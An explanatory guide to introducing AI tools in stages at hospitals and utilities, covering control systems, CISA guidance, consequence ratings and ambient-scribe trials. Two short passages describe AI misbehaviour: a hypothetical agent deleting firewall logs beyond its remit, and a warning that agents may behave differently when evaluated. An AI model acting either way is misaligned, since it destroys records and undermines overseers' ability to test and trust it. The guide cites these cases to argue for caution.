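# Introducing AI automation in stages at hospitals, public power utilities and water utilities

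## What AI response tools do, and what already protects the public

Something goes wrong every day at hospitals, public power utilities and water utilities, and each handles it with its own mix of staff, alarms, standing procedures and automatic equipment. An AI response tool is software added to this mix. It uses machine learning or a language model to detect operational events, triage them, recommend responses or act on them. Such events include a worn-out pump, a power cut, a patient getting worse and an intruder on the network.

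Anyone introducing an AI response tool needs to know what protections are already in place. A person, a relay or a few lines of fixed logic already does much of the work the tool could take on, and some of these are hard to improve on.

### A pump, a power line and a patient

A pump pushes treated water from a plant into a town's mains. A pressure sensor on the outlet pipe sends readings to a small industrial computer, called a programmable logic controller, which compares them with a target and speeds the motor up or slows it down. The sensor, the controller and the motor drive form a control loop. The motor drive is the loop's actuator, the part that changes the process. In other loops the actuator may be a valve or a breaker. Each cycle of a control loop takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards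 institute. Operators watch the loop on a screen, where they can change its target. The loops and the screens together are the control system. Operational technology, or OT, is the wider term for all the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, from this pump to a hospital's ventilation.

Now a bearing in the pump starts to fail. Vibration rises over several days and the outlet pressure drops. The controller speeds up the motor to compensate, which hides the fault for a while. Eventually an alarm sounds, an operator starts the standby pump and stops the failing one, and a mechanic opens up the failed pump in the morning. If nobody reacts in time, a temperature switch wired directly into the motor's starter cuts the power, even if the controller has crashed. That switch is an interlock, a fixed rule in wiring or simple logic that blocks or forces an action under a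 stated condition.

State rules add further protections. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's list for automated water plants includes alarms for power failure, critical equipment failure and out-of-range chemical feed; manual override of every treatment function; daily operator visits; and standby operators for the hours when a plant runs unattended. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Automatic Equipment* rule allows equipment to shut down a treatment process automatically, provided that a person restarts it. (Plants that treat only groundwater, in steps closed off from contamination, may start up automatically.) It makes sense to be stricter about starts, because a needless one can send badly treated water to a town, whereas a needless stop reduces pressure somewhat and requires some overtime. The simplest protection is spare equipment. Under Texas Administrative Code § 290.47, a water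 system seeking a particular state recognition must be able to meet average daily demand with its largest pump out of service.

Electrical faults leave less time to respond. When a branch falls across a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood, the current surges. A protective relay, which measures the current and trips a breaker above a set limit, cuts off the line in a fraction of a second, too quickly for a person to make the decision. The utility then has the slower task of finding the damaged stretch, isolating it and supplying everyone else by another route. A control-room operator can do this with a screen, a telephone and a crew in a truck, or the utility can automate it. The U.S. Department of Energy (2014) lists the components of an automated system, including remotely operated switches, line monitors, communication networks and reclosers, which are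 breakers that open on a fault and then close again to test whether it has cleared.

The municipal utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, uses conventional automation, which follows fixed rules, to restore power quickly. It installed more than 1,200 automated switches and sensors on 171 circuits, and annual outage minutes fell by 43.5% from 2012, according to the *Chattanooga Electric Power Board Case Study Distribution Automation*, a 2015 report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the utility. In one severe storm, the system restored power to 40,579 customers, nearly 56%, within one to two seconds. The annual figure is a before-and-after comparison, so mild weather could explain some of the decline, but luck is an unlikely explanation for restoration within two seconds. The utility, now called EPB, currently claims over 1,400 switches and 55% fewer outage minutes since launch. A machine-learning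 tool proposed for the same job would need to improve on that record, and crews would still have to remove fallen branches.

On a hospital ward, people do nearly all the monitoring and response. A nurse measures a patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level every few hours. Many hospitals use an early-warning score, which gives points for each abnormal reading and sets a total at which the nurse must call for help. A doctor or a rapid response team then decides what is wrong and starts treatment. The last protection is the resuscitation team. Some devices have interlocks (an infusion pump can block a dose above a set limit), but no switch puts a patient with sepsis into a safe state. So a tool that monitors patients for deterioration is arguably closer to the last line of defence than one that monitors a pump, even if it only sends a message.

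The temperature switch and the protective relay are small independent safety systems. Such systems detect a dangerous condition and force a safe state without relying on the control system or the AI. The larger version is the safety instrumented system, which NIST describes as sensors, a logic unit and final actuators that take over when a reading crosses a preset threshold. NIST says these systems are used mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. Engineers traditionally kept them physically separate from the control system so that a failure in one could not disable the other, although some newer designs let the two communicate.

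### The nine-agency guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives official advice on connecting AI to this kind of equipment. CISA wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre, in collaboration with the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, the FBI and the national cyber security bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

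The agencies state that all actions taken under the guidance are voluntary and that it overrides no existing legal duty. They thank outside contributors, including BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks. Several of those companies sell security products, and no hospital or water utility is named. The only worked business case, on maintaining an industrial generator, is fictional. The guidance is valuable as the considered judgement of security agencies, but readers will need to look elsewhere for evidence on how well particular tools perform.

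The agencies organise their advice under four principles:

- Understand AI. Owners and operators should learn its particular risks, train their staff, and know who is responsible for security at each point from design to maintenance.
- Consider AI use in the OT domain. This includes asking whether AI is the right answer at all, and whether an established capability would already do the job. It also covers the handling of operational data and what to demand of vendors.
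- Establish governance and assurance frameworks. Someone has to own the decisions, and testing has to continue after the purchase.
- Embed oversight and failsafe practices. People stay involved in critical decisions, and the process keeps running when the AI fails. (The agencies' own summary words this one slightly differently, as "safety and security practices", which can confuse anyone looking up a citation.)

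The NSA (2025) put the second principle more bluntly in its announcement, advising operators to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

John Riggi, cybersecurity adviser at the American Hospital Association (2025), recommended the guidance to hospitals for building systems: energy control, heating and ventilation, life-safety systems, door access, physical security and alarms. He listed no bedside tasks. A hospital can apply the same reasoning to its wards, but it will also need clinical evidence there.

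### Fixed rules, predictions, text and actions

Products labeled "AI" can use very different technologies. CISA and its partners count even ordinary control logic, which uses no machine learning, as a form of AI, though they aim their advice at machine learning, language models and agents. A buyer should therefore ask which technology a product uses.

Conventional automation follows rules that an engineer wrote down. A pump's control loop, a protective relay and an early-warning score on a paper chart all work this way. The same inputs produce the same output, and an engineer can check the rule before anyone depends on it.

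A predictive model learns its own rule from data. It might learn from years of vibration readings and repair records which pattern comes before a bearing fails. In the agencies' fictional generator case, the aim is a warning 30 days ahead. The model can catch combinations of signs that no engineer would have thought to write down. It can also suffer from what engineers call drift, losing accuracy without anyone noticing because a new pump or a changed process produces data unlike anything in its training set.

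Language models take a request in ordinary language and generate a reply. They are useful for summarising an alarm log or drafting a shift report. Developers usually build some randomness into them, so the same question can get different answers. The models also sometimes produce plausible but false statements.

An agent is software that uses a model to take actions as well as produce predictions or text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes the usual agent today as a language model with access to tools, outside data and memory. The centre wrote the guidance with five partner agencies, mainly for office computing. In one hypothetical scenario, an agent that installs software patches has write access across a company's file system. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The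 agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

The permission caused the damage in that story. It therefore helps to consider what kind of software a tool is separately from what it is allowed to do. A simple predictive model that can control a breaker has more authority than the most capable language model that can only draft emails.

### Where the software sits: the Purdue model

Engineers' standard tool for the first half of that problem is the Purdue model, which sorts industrial computers into levels, from the physical equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top. CISA and its partners use it to show where different types of AI typically go. The table applies their scheme to the water plant.

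| Level | At the water plant | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pressure sensor, motor drive | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | The controller that sets pump speed | Small pre-trained predictive models, for instance to spot anomalies on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and alarms | Predictive models that give early signs of equipment trouble |
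| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Work orders, email, reports | Language models and agents for office workflow; analysis of plant and office data together, including for threats |

Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3, and language models to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies describe these uses as "established and potential", so being listed in the table doesn't prove that a product works. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no persistent connection back in. Without that separation, a model's assigned level is a poor guide to what it can affect. For example, a language model on the office network that has a login for the pump controls has in effect reached level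 1.

In the reliability entry of their table of risks, the agencies write that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because it may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can give operators invented information. "Safety" here refers only to physical harm to people or property from the equipment, so the sentence covers deciding whether to trip an overheating pump but not drafting the maintenance report afterwards. The words "almost certainly" make it a strong judgement, short of a ban. It still seems the right default, because a ten-dollar temperature switch can make the same decision about the pump with no risk of inventing a reading.

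### Four stages of authority

The second half of the problem, what the software may do, is the one an organisation can settle gradually. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend phased deployment, with a tool gaining access and autonomy as operators come to understand its limits. They don't specify the number of phases, but four are enough for most purposes.

In an offline test, the team runs the tool on recorded data or test equipment, with no connection to the working plant or ward. CISA and its partners suggest starting with quick, crude simulations and moving on to realistic test rigs with real hardware before connecting the tool to production systems. In the next stage, a silent trial, the tool runs on live data and the team records its output, but the staff who make the decisions do not see it. At the recommendation stage, the tool proposes an action, and a named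 person must approve it before it is taken. The last stage is bounded automatic action, in which the tool may act without approval within limits on size, speed, duration and scope that it cannot change.

The stages go in this order because the same mistake does more harm at each one. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a tool for detecting failing pumps gives 20 warnings a month at every stage, and 14 of them are false. In a silent trial, an engineer spends an afternoon comparing those 14 with the repair records. At the recommendation stage, they could send mechanics on 14 wasted trips, and by the second month the mechanics may well have stopped believing the six real warnings. With automatic authority, the tool stops 14 healthy pumps, and if two of those stops fall on the same hot afternoon, the town loses pressure. An early stage lets the team find the fault before it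 does any harm, or while they can still undo the harm.

A tool's consequence level is a rating of how much harm follows if the AI is wrong, late or unavailable. How long to spend on each stage depends on this level, as does whether the tool should ever reach the last stage.

Introducing automation slowly also has drawbacks. Chattanooga's utility had planned to spend 10 to 12 years on its smart-grid programme, but a federal grant let it finish in two and a half, sparing customers many outages they would have had under the original schedule. But the grid's automated switches followed rules that engineers could inspect beforehand, which is much harder with a model that learned its own rules. The newest tools are also difficult to test. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents built on language models may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and that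 existing evaluations only partly capture real conditions.

For that reason, operators need to be able to reduce the AI's authority as well as expand it. CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds in advance at which a process reverts to non-AI systems. The fallback is the conventional automation or manual procedure that runs the process when the AI is off or has failed. For the pump, that is the old control loop and an operator who still knows how to start the standby by hand.

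## Choosing the first tasks by what happens if the AI is wrong

Two equally accurate tools can carry very different risks, because a bad chlorine dose can make a town ill while a bad crew schedule only wastes an afternoon. It therefore makes sense to choose the first tasks by how serious an error would be, and then compare software.

Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy's network of laboratories, has a method for doing this at electric utilities. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, set it out for grid operators of every size, including small municipal utilities trying AI for the first time. Two of the four named authors work at ScottMadden, a consultancy. The method has five steps:

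1. Find the problem. The team rates parts of the business, such as field operations or customer service, from 1 (ad hoc) to 5 (optimised), then writes down something specific that needs fixing. The authors' example is outage scheduling that takes planners six hours against a target of two, because crew skills, weather forecasts and equipment records sit in separate systems.
2. Pick a matching use from a catalogue of 25, each with a consequence level and a readiness level.
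3. Check whether the organisation is ready, starting with how it would handle the risks and going on to data, money, staff, regulation and objectives.
4. Write the plan. It covers what the tool will do, what it will not do, what a pilot must show before the tool goes into production, and whether to build it, buy it or work with a partner.
5. Choose the safeguards, from manual override to vendor contracts.

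A team can stop after the risk part of step 3, which the authors think fits into a single session. Idaho National Laboratory's web version, *COGNITO*, produces a report at that point for deciding whether to go further.

### Where the catalogue puts common uses

The catalogue is the most useful part for someone choosing a first task, because the authors give a reason for every rating.

| Consequence level | What a failure does | Examples | Main reason for the rating |
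|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wastes effort or misses a saving | Equipment health monitoring, work-order planning | Staff review the output, and ordinary inspections and scheduling carry on |
| Moderate | Costs money or worsens service | Demand forecasting, crew dispatch, detection of cyberattacks | Staff can still check or override the output, and the tool controls no grid equipment |
| High | Prolongs outages, damages equipment or endangers people | Fault location, outage management, wildfire detection | The output directly shapes decisions about switching, repairs or public safety |
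| Highest | Causes cascading outages or threatens lives | Automatic changes to grid protection, fully autonomous control | The tool acts in milliseconds to seconds, before anyone can check |

Three of these uses involve deciding where to send crews, and the rating rises as the time for review shrinks. Work-order planning is rated low because a planner can review next week's jobs before anyone leaves the depot. Real-time crew dispatch is rated moderate because a bad assignment lengthens an outage, though a dispatcher can overrule it. An outage management system is rated high because during a storm it may send crews to the wrong place while a hospital waits for power, and an error in its switching sequence could injure a line worker.

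Fault location is rated high partly because a wrong location sends crews to the wrong stretch of line and, in wildfire-prone areas, can delay the decision to cut the power. The rating also reflects that Jones and colleagues treat fault location as a step toward automatic control, in which software would isolate the fault on its own. Cyber detection is rated moderate because analysts have time to check an alert. Letting the same tool disconnect a suspicious device is a separate task, and its rating is different.

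When a team asks what happens if a wildfire detection AI is wrong, it needs to consider false alarms as well as missed fires. A missed fire can kill people, but a false alarm may lead the utility to shut off power to thousands of homes, including some where patients depend on electrical equipment.

The readiness levels measure how widely a use has been adopted, separately from its consequences. "Ready Now" means that many utilities already use commercial products, "Emerging" means pilots and early deployments, and "Future State" means research, typically three to five years or more from wide use. Wildfire detection is both Ready Now and high-consequence, so a product with many customers can still do serious harm if it is wrong. Both of the highest-consequence uses are Future State. One of them includes automatically rerouting power after a fault. Chattanooga's switches already do this with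 fixed rules, but the Future State rating applies to using a model that changes protection settings while it operates.

### When a low rating stops being true

Most of the low ratings reflect two safeguards. A person has time to review the AI's output before acting on it, and the conventional process continues in parallel. Equipment health monitoring has both, since engineers review a warning before working on a transformer, and periodic inspections continue whatever the AI reports.

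Both reasons depend on the utility's procedures rather than the software, and the utility can change those procedures without changing the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of a utility's 200 transformers develop a fault each year. The AI catches eight, and the annual inspection catches the other two. Pleased with the results, a manager cuts inspections to once every four years. The model is as accurate as before, but the faults it misses can now go unseen for years, so the use no longer deserves its low rating.

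A utility can easily make this mistake, because the savings it expected from the tool may depend on doing fewer inspections. The catalogue's description of predictive maintenance includes finding work that the utility can defer.

Review time can also disappear without anyone noticing. A planner may have time to review ten proposed jobs a day, but if she gets 300 on the morning after a storm, she will probably approve them in bulk. Somebody may later connect the scheduling tool directly to the crews' phones to save her the trouble, and then nobody will review the jobs before they go out.

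A sensible precaution is to write both conditions beside the rating, with the name of someone who would know if either changed. The hospital or utility should rate the task again whenever it lengthens inspection intervals, cuts staff or adds a connection to another system.

### The scoring sheet and its blind spot

The catalogue gives a general rating, and the workbook also has a scoring sheet for a utility's own circumstances. The team considers what would happen if the tool failed and gives a score from 0 (no impact) to 5 (high impact) in nine categories:

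- loss of service
- length of the outage
- safety
- damage to operational equipment
- privacy
- loss of critical data
- economic cost
- reliability statistics
- reputation and customer satisfaction

The team adds up the nine scores. A total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high.

For medium and high totals, Jones and colleagues require a longer analysis of three ways a tool can fail, which are being unavailable, inaccurate or late. For each one, the team writes down how it could happen, what the impact would be and how anyone would detect it. This is worth doing for any tool because the answers often differ a lot. If a tool that predicts pump failures goes down for a day, probably nothing happens. If a tool that locates faults is an hour late, the crew has already found the fallen branch, so the result is useless but harmless. A sepsis warning that arrives two hours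 late loses much of its value, even if it is accurate.

The sheet can understate a serious risk because it adds up nine categories that all count equally. A tool can score the maximum in three of them, including safety, and still total 15, which is low. Suppose, with invented scores, that a hospital tool watches for deteriorating patients. It gets a 5 for safety because a missed case could be fatal, a 3 each for lawsuits and bad publicity, and 0 for everything else. The total of 11 falls in the low band, so the team may skip the longer analysis of how the tool could fail.

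Jones and colleagues designed the sheet for electric grids, where a serious failure usually scores in several categories at once. The catalogue rating from step 2 also appears at the top of the sheet as a check. But they give no rule for when that rating and the sheet's result differ, and the catalogue's four levels don't line up with the sheet's three bands. The simplest fix is to let the worst single score set a minimum band, so that a 5 for safety makes a task high-consequence whatever the other eight categories add up to.

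### Four questions and six candidate tasks

A small organisation can do most of this sorting with four questions. The scale below, from 0 to 3, is illustrative.

- Can the action be undone? Score 0 if it can at no cost, 1 if it takes extra work or money, 2 if only in part, and 3 if not at all.
- How fast does harm develop? Score 0 for weeks, 1 for days, 2 for hours and 3 for minutes.
- How many people does one error reach? Score 0 for one person, 1 for a street or a ward, 2 for a neighbourhood or a whole hospital, and 3 for the town.
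- Would anyone notice? Score 0 if someone would catch the error before it did harm, 1 if the next routine check would show it, 2 if someone would have to go looking, and 3 if the harm itself would be the first sign.

The last question is the easiest to neglect. Bochman's *AI Guardrails #1*, the first of four papers for West Yost, a consultancy that carries out risk assessments for water utilities, shows why it matters with an invented case and invented figures. An AI tool reschedules a utility's pumps and saves $2 million in electricity in its first year. Every pressure change it causes is within normal limits, but together they slowly weaken the pipe joints, and in the second year a main bursts and does $100 million of damage. No alarm sounds, because nobody had needed to watch for that pattern before. The mechanism is plausible. A team that asked only about reversibility and speed would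 have approved the tool, since anyone can change a pump schedule back and the harm took more than a year.

A hypothetical town runs its own hospital, power utility and water utility, and is considering automating two tasks at each. All the scores in the table are made up. A task is low-consequence if no score is above 1, moderate if its worst score is 2, high if it has one 3, and highest if it has two or more 3s.

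| Candidate task | Undo | Speed | Reach | Notice | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: draft appointment letters, each read by a clerk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Low |
| Power: propose next week's crew schedule to a planner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Low |
| Water: warn of failing pump bearings while routine checks continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Low |
| Power: tell crews where a fault is | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Moderate |
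| Hospital: alert nurses to deteriorating patients while normal rounds continue | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | High |
| Water: adjust the chlorine dose without approval | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | Highest |

The town should start with the top three tasks. The administrative ones are the safest to begin with, provided they save enough time to be worth the effort.

The rule uses each task's worst score rather than its total because totals would have put fault location above the patient alerts, 7 to 6. That would treat a few hours without electricity as worse than a death, because the power cut affects more people.

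Fault location is rated one level lower here than in Cognito because the invented town has no wildfire risk and its crews inspect a line before they switch it back on. In dry hills, the "undo" rating would rise to 3 and the two overall ratings would agree. The catalogue is a starting point, and a team that departs from it ought to be able to give a reason like this one.

The scores also depend on the conditions written into each row. If the clerk approves a whole week's letters with one click, a single wrong instruction about fasting before surgery goes to every patient on the list, and the task is no longer low-consequence. The chlorine tool gets a 1 for "notice" on the assumption that a separate sensor would trigger an alarm. If the AI and the alarm rely on the same sensor, one faulty reading affects both, and the score should be 3.

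A physical limit can also reduce the harm. For any AI that influences equipment, Bochman asks which physical safeguard prevents a catastrophe if the AI is wrong. His answer for chemical dosing is a maximum feed rate that no software can exceed. This protects against an overdose but not against too little chlorine, which may be the more dangerous error if there are germs in the water.

### What the water sector offers, and what hospitals have to add

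Water utilities have plenty of general advice on AI, but the main industry bodies have been slower to rate individual tasks by consequence.

*AI Risk Management Frameworks Offer Practical Starting Points for Water Utilities* (2026), published by WaterISAC, the water sector's centre for sharing information about security threats, recommends that utilities start with an inventory of the AI they already use. This includes chatbots that employees use on their own and AI features that vendors have added to existing products. The paper then refers utilities to NIST's voluntary general risk framework, which asks an organisation to govern, map, measure and manage its AI risks. The inventory is good advice for any organisation, since a utility may find that it has already passed the first stage without deciding to. But the paper does not help a plant manager judge whether pump scheduling is riskier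 than leak detection.

*GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (Chandrasekeran, 2025), written for the International Water Association, lists AI uses by function. Its tables on operations, customer service and planning give a benefit for each use but no harms. Another table lists AI-written reports a few rows above "dynamic control of pumps & dosing", which is expected to lower running costs and emissions. The list is helpful for finding candidate tasks, but the reader has to sort them by risk.

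The Water Research Foundation's call for proposals, *Evaluating Scalability, Reproducibility, and Impact of GenAI and Agentic AI* (2026), mentions an AI adoption framework for water and wastewater utilities, also led by Chandrasekeran, which the foundation expected to publish in mid to late 2026. The call offers up to $200,000 for transferring each of four generative AI uses from a utility where it has worked to at least two others, with people kept in the loop. The foundation says utilities are only beginning to pilot agents, so for those it wants only a catalogue of existing uses and a trial of one "low-effort" example at a second utility. Proposals were due in May 2026 and the work should take 15 months, so the results can't arrive before the second half of 2027.

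Until then, Bochman advises that only the best-resourced water utilities should even consider experimenting with agents in or near operations, and that the other 99% should watch and learn. He puts the number of large US water and wastewater utilities at about 500, and the number of small and medium-sized ones at some 50,000. A consultancy in this field benefits when utilities feel they need help with governance, and Bochman helped to develop the engineering method on which Cognito is partly based, so his agreement with Cognito is weaker support than a stranger's would be. Some of his details also need checking. He quotes a foundation report on generative AI as published in September 2024, but the American Water Works Association's *Water sector organizations partner on innovative generative AI research project* (2025) announced the launch of the project behind the report in January 2025,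 and the foundation still listed the report as forthcoming in March 2026. Still, a small utility loses little by waiting, and waiting seems right for agents that could change pumps, valves or doses.

For much of a water system, the electric catalogue is a reasonable substitute. Pumps wear out much as transformers do, and both kinds of utility have to schedule crews. It doesn't suit water treatment, because people notice a power cut at once, but contaminated water can look and taste normal, and people will have drunk it by the time a laboratory result comes back. The utility should therefore rate treatment tasks higher than their nearest electrical equivalents, and decide how much higher with its own chemists and operators.

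A hospital has more to add to Cognito's sheet. The categories suit a hospital's building systems fairly well, because a ventilation fan or a backup generator is equipment like any other. On the wards, though, the sheet reduces everything that can happen to a patient to one score out of nine. A wrong dose, a missed bleed and a needless night in intensive care are very different harms, so nurses and doctors have to rate them separately. They also know what the normal process would catch. The same alerting tool has different consequences on a ward where nurses measure vital signs every four hours than on one where they do so every hour.

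### Data, staff and baselines

A low-consequence task can still fail if the organisation isn't ready for it, and that failure reduces the goodwill needed for the next task. Jones and colleagues list warning signs for each part of their readiness check. On data, the signs are that essential records don't exist or would take more than six months to collect, or that less than 80% of the data is complete. They don't explain how they chose 80%. On staff, the signs include total dependence on a vendor and technical people who don't understand the operation. On objectives, the main sign is that nobody has measured current performance, so nobody can tell later whether the tool improved it.

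They also describe a real but anonymous utility whose executives ordered staff to "implement AI for planned outage optimization". Plant managers, engineers and the finance department each understood the order differently. The readiness check then showed that the data was scattered across several systems in inconsistent formats, and that company agreements did not permit the ChatGPT-based approach the team had planned. The team cleaned up the data and switched to an approved service before writing any code, and finished the proof of concept on schedule. They have a framework to promote, and their account ends before the tool had done any useful work. But a few phone calls in the first week can uncover both kinds of problem.

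To be ready for the pump tool, the invented town's water department needs only several years of vibration readings and repair records with matching dates, a mechanic who has time to look at the tool's warnings, and a count of how many pumps failed without warning last year. If the repair records are on paper, typing them in is the first task.

Hospitals and utilities also have to control who gets their data. EPA, the US environmental regulator, has advised water systems to consider the risks of disclosing sensitive operational information, after AI companies filed public records requests for it. At least one company asked for all of a water system's 2026 control-system logs for treatment, distribution and wastewater. Those logs would help train a model, but they would also help an attacker learn how the plant runs.

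### Does network monitoring have to come first?

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert M. Lee (2026) argues that an organisation should also be able to see what is happening on its industrial networks before it adds AI to them. He says many operators already can't work out after an incident whether an attack, a malfunction or a human error caused it, and that software making its own decisions adds another possible cause. Attackers are also studying the same equipment, and he describes one group that spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. Lee is chief executive and co-founder of Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, so he has a commercial interest in this advice.

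His main figure comes from Dragos's own 2026 report, which found that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 days across the industry. Organisations that pay for comprehensive monitoring probably also have more security staff and better backups, so the monitoring may not explain the whole difference. The figure also concerns ransomware, so it is little help in estimating how quickly anyone would notice an AI tool giving bad advice.

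Bochman is more useful on this point, noting that a model that drifts or produces a fabricated answer does so through authorised access, so security monitoring has nothing to flag. The network traffic looks the same whether the recommended dose is right or wrong. To catch the error, someone has to compare the tool's output with what actually happened in the plant.

Lee's argument is strongest for tools that can send commands. If the town's chlorine tool were setting doses and one went wrong, the utility would need a record of every command, where it came from and what the sensors read at the time. Without that record, nobody could tell whether the cause was a bad model, a failed sensor, an operator's mistake or an intruder. For the three low-consequence tasks, his order of work is too strict. The letter-drafting and scheduling tools don't need to connect to an industrial network, and the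 pump tool can work on exported readings. The town needs to log what these tools produce and what happens next, but it can do that in a spreadsheet. Monitoring the plant's network is still a good idea for ordinary security reasons, but the town can try these three tools before that monitoring is in place.

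## Administrative work as the first stage

Two of the invented town's three starting tasks, the appointment letters and the crew schedule, are administrative. An administrative task is work on records, messages, schedules or documents that does not itself change equipment or treatment. Such work usually has both of the safeguards that support a low rating: a person reviews it, and staff can go back to an ordinary process. Hospitals have also run randomised trials of AI for one administrative task, drafting notes of patient visits, so the evidence for this use is better than for most uses of AI at a hospital or utility.

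### Trials of note-drafting

An ambient scribe is software that records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a note from it, which the clinician corrects and signs. Doctors have good reason to want one, since in a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency physicians cited in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, 31% reported spending more than six hours a week on records after hours.

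*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the larger of the two randomised trials published that year. The investigators assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or work as usual for two months. Nabla reduced the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The difference for DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so someone who used one all day might save more time.

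Work exhaustion fell by about 0.3 points with DAX and 0.2 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 4, though the Nabla result was just compatible with no effect. Physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. These safety findings are reassuring but limited, because the scribes ran in only about 15,000 visits and a two-month trial can't detect an error that misleads another doctor the following year.

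The University of Wisconsin's trial was smaller, with 66 practitioners, most of them doctors. They started using a scribe from the company Abridge in three randomly ordered waves, six weeks apart, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, found that the scribe saved about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) on notes per eight-hour day after the most extreme readings were removed. A reduction in work outside working hours was no longer statistically significant after a similar correction. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. For professional fulfilment, the trial's other main measure, *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports a gain too small to be statistically significant.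 Participants knew whether they had the scribe, and people who volunteer for a new tool may be inclined to rate it favourably.

A later, much larger study points to similar savings. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five US academic institutions with 6,772 who didn't. As The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight-hour day, and at least 780 of them used the scribe for under half their notes. The study was observational, so the adopters may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the certainty of the time savings as low and notes that two commercial products dominate the research.

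Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health and co-author of a paper on the two trials, put the time saved at 7 to 22 minutes a day in a post that OncoDaily republished. He warned that even this may be too high, and that hospitals hoping to pay for scribes with extra appointments may be disappointed. Wisconsin instead saved $4.4 million as the number of its practitioners using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35. This also removed a fallback, so if the AI fails, most of those practitioners will have to type their notes.

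A hospital is therefore on firmer ground buying a scribe to make the job less tiring than to see more patients.

### Setting up each task

The trials provide little evidence about inbox replies, scheduling or bed management, because in those tasks the reviewer often did not witness what the document describes. A doctor checking a visit note was at the visit, whereas a nurse checking a draft reply to a patient's message has only the message and the record to check it against. The patient may also act on the reply within minutes.

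The table suggests a starting arrangement for each task. In every row, the tool prepares something, a specific person checks it against a specific source, and staff still take the step that puts the document into effect.

| Task | The tool prepares | Who checks it, and against what | What the tool cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | A draft note | The clinician who saw the patient, against the transcript | Sign notes, enter orders or prescribe |
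| Inbox replies | A draft reply | The nurse or doctor who would have answered, against the patient's record | Send replies or decide which messages are urgent |
| Appointment scheduling | Proposed times | A clerk, against the urgency a clinician has set | Cancel or move existing bookings |
| Bed-management paperwork | Transfer forms and a list of free beds | The nurse in charge, against the ward itself | Choose which patient gets a bed |
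| Work orders and maintenance records | A draft order or a tidied log entry | The mechanic or supervisor, against the equipment | Close jobs or change inspection dates |
| Outage notices | A draft on a fixed template | The operator on duty, against the outage system | Publish |
| Planned-outage paperwork | Key details and possible conflicts | The outage planner, against the original request | Approve outages or write switching orders |
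| Compliance documents | A draft with a source for every figure | A named approver, against laboratory or meter records | Alter source data or submit reports |

Organisations also need a rule about which tools staff may use, since employees will otherwise choose their own. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned electric utilities, a team of 11 people from across Holland Board of Public Works in Michigan spent July 2024 to June 2025 writing guidelines. The utility's communications manager said it didn't want employees trying out the latest model on its equipment and data. The association also describes CDE Lightband, a utility that wrote a policy first, chose Google Gemini, and lets staff reach its AI programs only through its own dashboard. Anyone proposing a new use there has to show that it matters to the core business. A small utility could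 copy the dashboard cheaply and would then have one place to check who uses which tools.

### Utility paperwork in practice

Planned outages are a promising place to start. Before a crew can work on a line or a generator, somebody has to take it out of service. Before that, staff have to read the request, check it against other work and write up the result, which involves hours of reading.

In Cognito, Jones and colleagues describe a large investor-owned utility with several power plants, whose executives ordered the use of AI in outage planning. The team divided the work into four jobs: sequencing tasks, guiding junior planners, extracting lessons from old records and allocating resources. It chose to build the tool in-house because its planning process was unusual, and won approval for a phased pilot. Extracting lessons is safer than allocating resources, because it only produces something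 to read, while allocation comes close to deciding which plant gets the crew. A cautious team would start by using AI only to extract lessons for a few months. The written plan in Cognito also lists what the AI will not do, which becomes valuable later, when someone wants the tool to do more.

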